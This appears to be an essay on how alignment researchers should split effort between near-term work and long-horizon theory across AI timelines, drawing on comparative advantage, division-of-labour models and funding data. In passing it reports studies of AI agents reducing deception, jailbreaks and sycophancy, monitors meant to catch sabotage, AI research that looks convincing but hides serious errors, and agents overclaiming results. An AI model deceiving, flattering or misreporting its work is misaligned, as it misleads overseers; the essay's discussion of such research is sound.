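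| Chance of AI within five years | Nothing carries over | Half carries over | Half carries over, and early work has triple leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

The researcher gave even odds that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, while Ord gives 20% for transformative AI, a somewhat different event. The triple leverage is Levin's tentative multiplier. Carry-over raises the threshold by 0.5 in both rows, which triples it for someone with Ord's timelines. So the carry-over claim should worry people with long timelines more than people with short ones.

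How much near-term work carries over varies by project. For example, a general method for evaluating monitors will outlast a monitor tuned to one company's coding agents. MacAskill and Taylor point out that near-term work also builds a research community that can move on to other problems. If AI came late, those researchers would bring useful skills to the theory, but they would still have to start it from the beginning.

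The researcher used "most people" to mean most of the labour supply, weighted by quality. Experienced people therefore count for more, so much of his advice fits the proposal. The disagreement is about the students and academics who could do either kind of work fairly well.

### Leaving the theory to AI

Ord's remark about later tools is now the most pressing version of the objection. The argument is that AI might finish in months theoretical work that would take people ten years, so people should do near-term work until AI is ready to start on the theory.

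OpenAI said in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher working on both deep learning and alignment, under human supervision, by March 2028.

Suppose a theory would take ten years to develop without AI's help, and AI starts speeding up every step in January 2029, nine months after OpenAI's target. A researcher can start in January 2027 or wait until January 2029. The percentages are the chances of finishing before transformative AI arrives, based on Ord's distribution.

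| AI's effect from 2029 | She starts in 2027 | She starts in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| None | End of 2036 (59%) | End of 2038 (50%) |
| Twice as fast | End of 2032 (76%) | End of 2033 (71%) |
| Ten times as fast | Autumn 2029 (about 90%) | End of 2029 (about 90%) |

A two-year head start saves two years if AI doesn't speed up the research, one year if AI doubles the pace, and about ten weeks if AI makes the work ten times as fast. In the last case, she should clearly spend 2027 and 2028 on something else.

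But the bottom row is too optimistic. If AI could do ten years of theory in one, transformative AI would probably be close, so the chance of finishing in time would be lower than Ord's general distribution implies. MacAskill and Taylor expect that if AI research is automated by 2027, people will have only limited time to use AI researchers before far more capable systems follow.

AI also won't speed up every step equally. Suppose it makes half of the work on the theory ten times as fast but has no effect on the other half, finding the right definitions. The theory would then take five and a half years if work started in 2029. Someone who spent 2027 and 2028 on the definitions would save two full years, the same as if AI gave no help. The value of starting early therefore depends heavily on which kinds of research AI does well.

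### Research with a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested AI agents on ten problems that researchers can already measure, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of past research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes and got a score. It then shared the result with the other agents and tried again.

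The score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Raising a safety score from 40% to 70% would close half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each problem and combined the improvements with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

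The agents found methods that worked on all ten problems. The improvements held up on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held up in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%.

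Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so some of their lead was luck. The cost difference matters more in deciding whether to defer research. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the human researchers received $150.

In another test, 30 runs began with a human idea and 30 let the agents choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Both still drew on human research, because all 60 runs began with a survey of literature written largely by people. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on an approach that human researchers published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a run on that problem, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although they tried this only once.

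So the agents were very good at improving on an existing approach when they had a number to aim for. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had earlier found, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, that agents also outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. Near-term human work on problems like these may soon be worth much less. An engineer who planned to spend 2028 reducing sycophancy could find that agents had already tried hundreds of methods at a few dollars an hour. The argument for deferring to AI therefore applies as much to some near-term work as to the theory.

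### Research without a score

A theory of agents has no benchmark for measuring progress. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on work more like this. It took the main research question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. One was about the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when data in a table has shifted away from what a model was built to handle. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate computing power to answer each question and write a paper. The original papers' authors then graded the results.

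They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help apart from some fixes to the software that ran them, and their first hypotheses resembled the human authors' own early ideas. They went wrong when those ideas ran into trouble. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it had been trying to build could exist, which one grader called a huge leap from a few failed attempts.

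The agents received plenty of criticism from AI reviewers, including many of the points human graders later made, but they mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. This is a bad habit for anyone looking for definitions, because the first few will probably fail and the researcher has to judge whether to repair them or start again with a different idea.

These results are good evidence about mid-2026 agents but weak evidence about agents in 2029. The sample was only two papers, the graders knew that AI had written the work, and some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, but stronger models have come out since. The agents had six days for questions that had taken people months, although both Opus runs left more than half of their model budget unspent.

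### What people would have to start

The two studies suggest that people should use their head start to work on the parts of long-horizon research that come before there is a way to score results. In the theory of agents, this means proposing definitions of a goal or of accepting correction, and working out what would count as evidence that a definition is wrong. If that goes well, AI could take over much of the rest, such as proving theorems and running experiments on trained networks. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar division for their problems, with people choosing or building the benchmarks and AI agents searching for methods.

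Building measures can itself take years. Chen and colleagues' agents could try so many methods because each took about half an hour to train. But some failures may appear only when an AI system has worked on its own for days, and rare ones may not appear in any practical test. Researchers who want agents to fix such failures in 2030 need to first find reliable ways to detect them. This work would also be useful if AI came sooner, so it should appeal even to someone who accepts most of the objection.

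People will also have to judge the research that AI systems produce. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes how automated alignment could fail even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage it. On research tasks that are hard to supervise, an AI system might produce work that looks convincing but contains a serious mistake. If neither people nor other AI systems notice, a company could train its next model wrongly believing it to be safe.

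Suppose AI produces a 200-page theory of agents in 2029, and its definition of accepting correction has a subtle gap. A mathematician who has spent two years trying out her own definitions is more likely to notice the gap than an engineer who has spent those years building monitors. Even if AI arrived too soon for her to finish her own theory, working on it would have been useful training. Long-horizon work can therefore be valuable on short timelines, at least for a small number of people.

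AI might also do the checking. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. But both papers were poor, so these rejections don't show whether the reviewer could distinguish bad research from good or would have rejected any paper. A company would need to know which before relying on such a reviewer to approve a theory.

### MIRI's change of priorities

In its 2024 strategy update, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit long known for theoretical alignment research, said that alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. It made public communication and policy its top priority but continued to support some technical research. By December, MIRI (2024) thought an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely without an international government effort to suspend frontier AI research.

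MIRI, an organisation with expertise in long-horizon theory, moved most of its attention to something more urgent because it thought the research would take too long and wanted to gain time. As it explained in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), it had become more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier AI development for long enough to find a realistic way forward. The move resembles the objection in practice, but MIRI didn't think the research could wait without loss.

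The objection leaves out the option of changing the probability of each timeline, as MIRI wants to do. The planner with 500 people takes her two dates as given, and so does a researcher who weighs her plans by the probability of each timeline. One person's effect on those probabilities would usually be tiny, but even a small shift towards later dates would make everyone's long-timeline bets more valuable.

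MIRI's plan also needs people to do the research. If governments stopped frontier development in 2029 and nobody had studied the theory of agents by then, the field would spend the first years of the pause training researchers. Students who start long-horizon research now would be ready to use the extra time.

MIRI's judgement is unusually pessimistic, and many researchers don't share it. Even for those who agree with MIRI, the objection is little reason to switch to near-term work, because MIRI's doubts were about the whole field of alignment, near-term work included. A theorist who agreed might leave research for policy, but she would have no obvious reason to start building monitors.

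## Comparative advantage between researchers

If some long-horizon research has to start now, the people who do it will have less time for near-term work. The proposal is to choose them by comparative advantage, which is easy to confuse with absolute advantage (being better than others at a task) and with personal fit.

Suppose that each of three researchers can spend a year on either kind of work. The table shows how many units of useful output each would produce. The numbers are invented.

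| Researcher | Near-term output | Long-horizon output | Long-horizon output ÷ near-term output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company engineer | 10 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Student | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Tenured theorist | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Personal fit measures how well one person suits one kind of work. The engineer and the theorist fit long-horizon work equally well, since each would produce 4 units. But the field loses 10 near-term units if the engineer does that work and only 1 if the theorist does, so the theorist has the comparative advantage in it. The student comes next, ahead of the engineer, even though the engineer has an absolute advantage over the student in both kinds of work.

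### The cut-off

A researcher should choose long-horizon work if her output there, multiplied by the value of each unit, is larger than the same product for near-term work. Rearranged, the condition is:

long-horizon output / near-term output > value of a near-term unit / value of a long-horizon unit

The left side varies by researcher, while the right side is the same cut-off for everyone. If near-term and long-horizon units are equally valuable, the cut-off is 1, so the student and the theorist take long-horizon work and the engineer doesn't. If near-term units are worth twice as much, the cut-off is 2 and only the theorist takes long-horizon work.

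The value of a unit of work depends on how probable each timeline is and how much leverage work has in it. The earlier calculation of how much near-term work carries over to later timelines gives a range of cut-offs. It rests on the assumption that a unit of long-horizon work is worth 0 if transformative AI arrives within five years and 1 if it arrives later.

| Chance of AI within five years | Assumptions about near-term work | Cut-off | Who takes long-horizon work |
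|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None of its value carries over | 0.25 | All three |
| 20% | Half carries over | 0.75 | Student and theorist |
| 50% | Half carries over | 1.5 | Theorist (the student could do either) |
| 50% | Half carries over, and early work has triple leverage | 3.5 | Theorist |

The three women are the same in every row. Their ratios rank them for long-horizon work, and beliefs about timelines and leverage determine how many of them, starting from the top, should do it.

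The order doesn't follow age either. The theorist is probably the oldest of the three and has the highest ratio. A second student who programs well but struggles with abstract mathematics might produce 3 near-term units or 1 long-horizon unit. Her ratio of 0.33 is lower than the engineer's, so she should be the last of the four to take a long-timeline bet, even though she is young.

Age nearly settles the question for someone still at school, because her near-term output is almost zero and her ratio of later to near-term output is therefore very high. But a 22-year-old who could finish a useful paper on a fellowship next year would give up that output if she spent the year preparing for later work instead.

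### A field with many students

The cut-off also depends on what other researchers work on. The first few people working on a problem usually each add more than the hundredth does, so the value of a unit of long-horizon work falls as more people produce it.

Suppose a field has 10 engineers, 200 students and 10 theorists with the outputs in the first table, and that a 1% increase in total long-horizon output is worth as much as a 1% increase in total near-term output. The cut-off then equals total long-horizon output divided by total near-term output.

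If all the students do near-term work and the theorists do long-horizon work, near-term output is 500 and long-horizon output is 40. The cut-off is then 0.08, so every student, and even every engineer, has reason to switch to long-horizon work. If all the students switch, near-term output falls to 100, long-horizon output rises to 640, and the cut-off rises to 6.4, so even the theorists should do near-term work. The best division puts about 118 students on long-horizon work and 82 on near-term work, which brings the cut-off to 1.5, the students' ratio. If a 1% increase in near-term output were worth twice as much as a 1% increase in long-horizon output, about 74 students should do long-horizon work.

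So 200 people at the same career stage, with identical abilities, should do different things. Real students differ, and those with the highest ratios should take the long-timeline bets. Giving all such bets to students would be a mistake in any field where most people are students. AI safety may be such a field, given how many people now finish fellowships each year.

The ratios also change with practice. Five years of theory would raise a student's long-horizon output, and five years at a company would raise her near-term output, so two students who start with the same ratio could end up with very different ones. For students near the cut-off, having some specialise in each direction may matter more than which students choose which.

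### Teams and mentors

The example treats each person's output as independent of everyone else's. Some research, though, achieves very little until enough people are doing it. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, a philosophy paper about how scientists should spread themselves across rival methods, describes this with an S-shaped curve. If a method needs m people to reach its full chance of success, then n people achieve this share of it:

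3(n/m)² − 2(n/m)³

In a programme that needs 40 people, the first 4 achieve less than 3% of what the full team could, while another 4 who join when the team has 18 add about 15 percentage points. A theorist who applies the cut-off rule individually could correctly conclude that her own contribution would be negligible. So could 39 others, even though all 40 would have succeeded together.

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and the research group Timaeus founded the nonprofit Resolution in 2026 on a similar argument. It plans to have the equivalent of 40–80 full-time staff within two years, working on several theoretical approaches to alignment. The founders expect progress in one area to fill gaps in another. They also point out that groups in separate organisations that share ideas every six months would have very few exchanges if superintelligence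 is only a few years away. Their launch announcement is also meant to attract recruits and donors, and they acknowledge that all their bets could fail.

Students also depend on supervisors. Suppose a student produces 3 long-horizon units if a theorist supervises her and 1 otherwise. Without a supervisor, her ratio drops from 1.5 to 0.5. If each theorist can supervise five students, the ten theorists can support 50, and most of the other 68 students who were going to do long-horizon work should do near-term work instead. Supervising may also be the best use of the theorists' own time. If supervising five students cuts a theorist's own output from 4 to 2 but raises each student's from 1 to 3, the field gains 8 units.

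This is a problem for the proposal because students have fewer people to learn from if experienced people do the urgent work. Resolution may make the shortage worse for a while. It plans to hire experienced researchers but not people who still need substantial mentoring. Its founders say this could unintentionally reduce opportunities for newcomers, and they have asked for ideas on how the field could create postdoc-like positions for younger researchers with their own agendas.

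### Whether anyone should set shares for the field

Pay is a poor guide to which kinds of alignment researchers are most needed. In many labour markets, a shortage of one kind of worker raises their pay, and people respond without knowing why the shortage exists. In alignment, companies can offer more than universities or charities because they expect to make money from AI, while most of the people who would benefit from a theory of agents have no way to pay for it. For example, Resolution pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually do but won't match the equity that frontier companies offer. An engineer who chose a job by pay would therefore join a company whether the field was short of engineers or of theorists.

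Under Lawsen's 2023 post on PhDs, Tristan Cook suggested that the community estimate how many of its members should do a PhD, allowing for personal fit. He didn't think anyone had done this. Since most forecasts had moved earlier in the preceding years, he thought the best number had probably fallen, and he worried that telling people not to think much about timelines would push too many of them into doctorates. (He called this last guess highly speculative.)

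Lawsen replied that they probably disagreed somewhat about how far the best number had moved, but that their more important disagreement was about planning. He thought it usually wasn't sensible to start by deciding what fraction of the community should do each kind of work. He acknowledged that he hadn't argued for this view, and he didn't do so before the thread ended.

There is a case against having a planner decide what share of researchers should prepare for each timeline. A planner doesn't know that a particular student has a wonderful supervisor or hates working alone, and those facts can change her output several times over. The planner's estimate of the right shares could also be badly wrong, and everyone who followed it would make the same mistake. When forecasts move as much as they did between August and November 2026, the shares would need frequent revision, but a doctorate takes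 five years.

But individuals making this decision still need information about the whole field. In the example with 200 students, nobody can work out the cut-off without knowing roughly how many others are doing each kind of work. Without that information, the students could all make the same choice even if each judged her own fit perfectly.

Cook's framing of the question as a bar for personal fit suggests a compromise. Someone could publish a rough estimate of the bar, for example that long-horizon work currently looks worthwhile for people who would produce at least one and a half times as much there as elsewhere, and let people judge whether they meet it. This would help coordinate their choices, as prices do in a market, without anyone assigning jobs. The units of output would be hard to define, but an adviser could offer rougher guidance, for example that the field has more good applicants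 for theory than people to supervise them.

### Todd's 70/15/15 split

In the same discussion, Benjamin Todd considered a hypothetical case with a one-third chance each of timelines under ten years, medium timelines and longer ones. He thought it might be best for the community to put something like 70% of its effort into the shortest third and 15% into each of the others, because it can have more impact if timelines are short. Some people would still build skills for the long term, but fewer than usual.

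Todd offered the numbers as an illustration and didn't derive them. If each doubling of effort on a timeline does the same amount of good, scaled by that timeline's leverage, the best share of effort for each timeline is proportional to its probability times its leverage. With equal probabilities, a 70/15/15 split implies that leverage in the shortest third is about 4.7 times as high as in either of the others. If it were only 1.2 times as high, the split would be about 38/31/31. Levin's tentative multipliers of 3, 1 and ⅓ would give 69/23/8, although his periods are different from Todd's. MacAskill and Taylor's estimates, which favour AI in 2035 over AI in 2027, are a reason to doubt that short timelines have anywhere near 4.7 times the leverage.

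The 70% also includes some longer-term work. A five-year doctorate could be part of it, because it can be useful within ten years. The split describes the whole field, so no researcher has to spend 15% of her week on the 2040s. If the field has the right people for each part, most of them can work full time on one kind of timeline.

### How credit divides scientists

Kitcher wanted to know how scientists spread themselves across problems, since usually nobody decides how many should work on each. He imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule, either by X-ray crystallography or by guessing and building models. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to succeed, so the chemists, who each want to use the best method, all choose it. If crystallography fails on this molecule, nobody finds the structure.

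Suppose there are 100 chemists, that crystallography has at most a 60% chance of success and model-building at most 30%, and that only one of the methods can work. Kitcher's simpler formula gives the chance that a method succeeds with n people on it as

p(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the method's maximum chance and k is how quickly it responds to extra people. With k set to 0.1, 100 chemists on crystallography have a 60% chance of finding the structure. The best division, with about 54 on crystallography and 46 on models, raises the chance to 89%.

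Kitcher then supposes that the chemists care only about winning a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to get it. Each chemist in a crowded group is less likely to win the prize if their method succeeds, so some move to the less promising method. They settle with about 68 on the more promising method and 32 on the other, which leaves the community's chance of success less than one percentage point below the maximum. As a group, these selfish chemists do far better than chemists who only want to use the best method.

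Science has a similar prize, because the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit. Strevens (2003) argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* that this rule allocates effort especially well when a second success adds little after the first. The philosophers Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) explain in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* that Strevens also considers rewarding each scientist according to how much she adds to her project's chance of success. This scheme resembles the cut-off rule, since both depend on what one more person would contribute.

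Muldoon and Weisberg doubted that scientists know enough about each other's work for this to happen. They simulated 500 scientists choosing between two projects with equal rewards and the same maximum chance of success, one of which needed more people to reach that maximum. They scattered the scientists over a 35-by-35 grid and let each see only the colleagues within a certain distance. When everyone could see everyone, most worked on the harder project, which was the best division for a field of that size. When each could see those within 12 units, or about 37% of the field, most chose the easier project. Below 7 units, or about 13% of the field, nobody worked on the harder one.

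The scientists went wrong because each acted as if the few colleagues she could see were the whole field, and in a small field the easier project is the better choice. The distances at which this happened depended on how densely the scientists were packed, so the percentages don't apply to alignment. But a newcomer to alignment who knows fifty people also sees only part of the field, and she may think a theory that needs many contributors has too few to be worth joining.

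Credit is also less reliable in alignment than in Kitcher's chemistry example. He assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer, but alignment researchers may take years to agree that a definition of accepting correction is right. A prize awarded in 2040 won't attract many people who expect transformative AI in 2035, even if the research could still help on longer timelines. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) adds that the priority rule discourages scientists from repeating each other's experiments, which matters if a company relies on one team's claim that a monitor catches sabotage.

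Kitcher also found that his prize-seekers can all get stuck on the popular method if a method follows the S-shaped curve and the community is large, because one person who leaves can't achieve anything alone. His solution was for a laboratory director to switch and take her whole group with her. Resolution is a real case of several people moving together. Its founders included Daniel Murfet, who had given up tenure in pure mathematics to work on alignment at Timaeus.

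### What funders pay for

Funders can change the division more directly than credit does. The Alignment Project, which UK AISI created in 2025, pays for independent research on controlling AI systems and on designing them not to take dangerous actions. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project's first round received over 800 applications from 42 countries, of which it shortlisted 101 and funded 60. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports total funding of over £27 million, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

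Many of the recipients bring expertise from other fields. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economists with named professorships, are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI, including what an AI system should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a training method whose results might be easier to predict. LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

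People like Bergemann and Morris fit the role of the theorist in the example well. They have a skill that few alignment researchers share, and the field loses little near-term work when they move into alignment, because they probably weren't going to build monitors. But UK AISI didn't divide the money by timeline. It assessed the first applications for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. A judge who wants feasible and actionable research could easily prefer a two-year project to a ten-year one.

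OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* justifies the company's £5.6 million ($7.5 million) grant partly by comparative advantage. It says frontier labs are well placed to do research that needs their models and a lot of computing power, but don't have a comparative advantage in many other useful kinds of inquiry. OpenAI wants outside researchers to work on foundational ideas that would matter even if today's methods stop scaling. The company has an interest in describing its own role favourably, but the division it suggests is sensible. It is also fairly close to the proposal's, since timelines are likely to be longer if today's methods stop scaling.

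The largest single grant for theory went to Resolution. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes an award of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Alexander Berger, chief executive of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, called it the funder's biggest technical AI safety grant yet, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). At the exchange rate OpenAI used, the full award is more than four times the Alignment Project's total.

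Resolution complicates the proposal because it does theory on a short timeline. Its founders think superintelligence may arrive within a few years, and they intend to use AI to speed up the mathematics and experiments. They considered joining a company but decided against it, partly because they feared being drawn into urgent work there. They think the same pull exists at Resolution. A theorist deciding whether to join would need to estimate how much theory she would produce in a fast, heavily automated programme and how much in slow work at a university, and her comparative advantage could lie in either.

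Students get much smaller sums for long programmes. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* supports students who study cooperation and how AI systems behave towards one another. It gives each fellow $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing and productivity, plus small equipment grants. The 2027 round doesn't cover tuition or living costs, so students need other funding for those. Fellows must apply for an extension each year. UK AISI's *Grants* lists project awards but no PhD fellowship. Its Challenge Fund, for instance, offers £50,000 to £200,000 for research on AI security and normally pays monthly in arrears, subject to reports on milestones. Those terms would be awkward for someone who expects to spend two years testing definitions that may prove wrong.

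Short programmes are easier to find. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes a fellowship that runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 and pays a monthly stipend. Fellows work on subjects such as safety evaluation, robustness and the oversight of agents, and OpenAI expects each to produce a substantial output such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. Two weeks on Anthropic's fellowship pay more than a Cooperative AI fellow's whole annual budget, although that budget is on top of whatever the student's university pays her. A newcomer who goes where alignment money is easiest to get will often end up doing near-term work, whereas the proposal would have many newcomers do longer-term work.

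The Alignment Project could have corrected some of this by paying professors who take on students. UK AISI had said it would open another round in summer 2026, but later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year. It still expected to offer other academic grants.

### Counting effort by timeline

Nobody seems to have published a count of how much effort the field puts into each timeline, though Delaney suggested in *What timelines to act on* that someone make one. Levin suspects that the field may already be close to his preferred division, but he gives no figures.

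Adding up grants by topic wouldn't be enough, because the topic doesn't determine when the work will be useful. Bergemann and Morris's work might help a company in 2028 or a regulator in 2045, and Resolution's theorists are racing to finish in the next few years. A head count would also mislead. In the example field, engineers are fewer than 5% of the people but would produce 38% of the near-term output under the best division.

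A count would matter most to people near the cut-off. In three of the four cases in the table of cut-offs, the engineer should do near-term work and the theorist should do long-horizon work, so learning that the field has somewhat more theorists than expected would rarely change either choice. The student's best choice does change within the same range, and she alone has to commit to several years of training before finding out. Funders could collect most of the information she needs by asking each grantee how many people are on the project and when they expect somebody to use the results.

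## When matching becomes an excuse

A student near the cut-off has to estimate her own output in each kind of work, and she usually already knows which answer she would like. If she loves theory, she can follow the whole argument for matching, conclude that the field needs her to spend ten years on theory, and be wrong without noticing her mistake.

One reply to Kidd's post, *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, describes newcomers who said they had chosen a PhD because "if timelines were so short I'd have basically no impact", or who cited the probability that some report gave for early AI. The commenter thought they trusted the reports too much and badly underestimated what they could do on short timelines, especially outside research, in governance or outreach.

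Researchers who match their work to timelines very often settle on the plan they wanted before they started. The worry is that forecasts differ enough to support almost any plan, and that people can easily skew estimates of their own impact. Evidence about long-timeline bets also comes late, so a mistake can last for years.

### A forecast for every plan

The table below reuses the invented scores for the student comparing a research job, a doctorate and a long theoretical programme. Only the probabilities change from row to row.

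| Forecast | By end of 2031 | 2032–2038 | After 2038 | Job now | Doctorate | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60% | 20% | 20% | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Ord's | 20% | 30% | 50% | 5.3 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| Late | 10% | 10% | 80% | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.3 |

Someone who accepts the November view of Lifland and colleagues might hold something like the early forecast. The late one gives transformative AI a 20% chance by the end of 2038, close to the Forecasting Research Institute panel's figure for its own, more demanding event. Each plan is therefore the best one on some forecast that well-informed people could defend. (Theory's lead in the last row is fragile. If she put 5% on the first period and 15% on the second, the doctorate would win again.)

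In his essay for Forethought, Ord warns against picking whichever credible timeline is convenient, but a student can do this without saying anything false. Ord thinks some of the disagreement about timelines comes from people describing different parts of the same distribution. One person says AI could transform the world within a few years, and another says it is more likely to take ten or twenty. Both statements are true on Ord's own distribution, so a student who wants to do theory can repeat the second and leave out the first.

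She can also use the uncertainty as a reason to put off the decision and carry on as she is. Ord considers this a mistake too, because he doubts the uncertainty will clear up before the events arrive.

### Scores that nobody can check

Her scores are even easier to skew than the probabilities. Under Ord's forecast, theory ranks above the doctorate if she scores her theoretical work after 2038 at just over 12 instead of 9. Nobody could show that 12 is too high, since she chose the units. If she also moves ten percentage points of probability from 2032–2038 to the later period, a score of 11 is enough.

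*Personal fit is different from the thing that you already like* (Joris P, 2024) describes newcomers to effective altruism who skewed their estimates in this way. Many wanted to work on a problem they already cared about, such as climate change or gender equality. Because they had studied the problem and felt motivated, they concluded that their personal fit was excellent, and therefore that working on it was the best thing they could do. Joris P thought many of them had overestimated their fit, underestimated how much careers differ in impact, or mistaken devotion to one cause for a wish to do as much good as possible.

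One reader of the post described a more general pattern in which people look for a quantity in the argument that is vague, or that only they can claim to know, and rate it high for conclusions they like and low for the others. Personal fit is open to this because it is both vague and private.

*Elastic Justification* (Hsee, 1996) distinguishes the factors a person thinks she should consider in a judgment from those she wants to consider but knows she shouldn't. A student who wouldn't write "I find engineering dull" in her table of scores can still give engineering a 4 where a neutral observer would give it a 6.

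Leaving out part of an argument can also serve as an excuse. In his calculation for a long project, Ord takes off 20% for the chance that transformative AI arrives first. But he adds that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which raises the value of direct work done today. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late. A student who likes long projects can easily overlook this and consider only the 20%.

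### Mistakes that last

An engineer who has misjudged her talent for building monitors will probably find out within a year, because her monitors will miss too much sabotage. A theorist who has misjudged her research programme may take much longer to find out. Suppose that a promising ten-year programme has nothing to show after two years 90% of the time, and a hopeless one 99% of the time. Two years without results should then lower the theorist's confidence that her programme is promising only from 50% to 48%. For a monitor project, the chances of having nothing to show after two years might be 10% if it is promising and 80% if it is hopeless, so the same two years would lower the engineer's confidence from 50% to 11%.

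Another reply under Kidd's post points out that revisiting plans often, as he advises, isn't enough if the plan produces little new evidence. A theorist who reviews her programme every six months can honestly reach the same conclusion each time, because nothing has happened that could change it.

### How much her own verdict is worth

Suppose theory is the best plan for 30 of every 100 students who love it. Because they love it, 90% of those 30 students conclude that it is best for them, and so do 70% of the others.

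| | Theory is best for her | Something else is best | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She concludes "theory" | 27 | 49 | 76 |
| She concludes "something else" | 3 | 21 | 24 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Of the 76 who choose theory, 27 are right, or 36%. A student who began with a 30% chance that theory was best for her has thought hard, reached a verdict, and gained six percentage points. The general rule uses odds:

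odds after = odds before × (chance of this verdict if true / chance of this verdict if false)

Here the odds are 30/70 × 90/70, or about 0.55, which is a probability of 36%. A student with no preference, who would conclude "theory" 80% of the time when that was true and 20% of the time when it was false, would go from 30% to 63%.

We learn more from a researcher who loves theory when she decides against it. Theory was the best choice for only 3 of the 24 such researchers who decide against it, so the probability that it was best for her falls from 30% to 12.5%.

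These rates are invented, but they illustrate how bias weakens a verdict as evidence without reversing it. The student's confidence still rises, from 30% to 36%, and a plan with a 36% chance of being the best of three could easily be the favourite. If her earlier research and her teachers' opinions had already justified 80% confidence, the same biased verdict would raise it to 84%, and she should probably go ahead.

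Bias also affects whose advice she hears. Zhang (2021), in *The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism*, argues that motivated reasoning does more damage when there is selection in who makes which arguments. A newcomer who asks theorists whether to do theory hears from the 76 who chose it and not from the 24 who decided against it. If none of the 76 has left since, almost two-thirds of them would have done better elsewhere.

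### Suspicious convergence

Gregory Lewis, a doctor who has written for the effective altruism community, gave this pattern its usual name in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*. In his example, Oliver argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor replies that she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver then argues that the opera is best for that too. Things that are good for the arts may tend to be good for welfare, but the best option for one goal is seldom the best for another.

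The coincidence is more surprising when there are more options and when the two qualities are less closely correlated. Suppose a student's enjoyment of a plan and the good it would do both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.5. If she has two plans, her favourite is also the more useful one 67% of the time. With three plans it is the most useful 53% of the time, and the chance keeps falling as the list grows. So it is unremarkable for a student with three offers to say that her favourite is also the most useful. It would be much stranger if, out of every job in AI safety, the best one for her were on the topic of her undergraduate dissertation.

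Lewis notes that Oliver could be biased and still be right, and that an accusation of bias usually just produces a counter-accusation. Oliver might also know more about opera than his critics do. To tell bias from expertise, Lewis suggests looking at which of the two ideas people met first. In alignment, one could compare students who heard about AI risk before choosing a subject with students who heard about it afterwards. If both groups chose theory equally often, prior attachment would be a poor explanation.

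He also describes a sign that people can look for in themselves, a large change of mind that leaves their plans untouched. Suppose a student said in August 2026 that she was doing a theoretical PhD because transformative AI was probably fifteen years away. In November she accepted a much earlier forecast, and now she says the PhD is worthwhile because somebody has to check the theories that AI systems write. The new reason may be good, but her plan evidently didn't depend on the old one. Lewis suspected himself of something similar, since he doubted that his decision to stay in medicine was based on the merits.

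Ord's essay contains a mild case of this too. His example of a long project that is still worth doing after discounting for timelines is a book, and he writes books. This doesn't make his arithmetic wrong, and he had earlier reached the opposite conclusion. But someone who doesn't enjoy writing should work out the benefits of a book for herself before adopting his answer.

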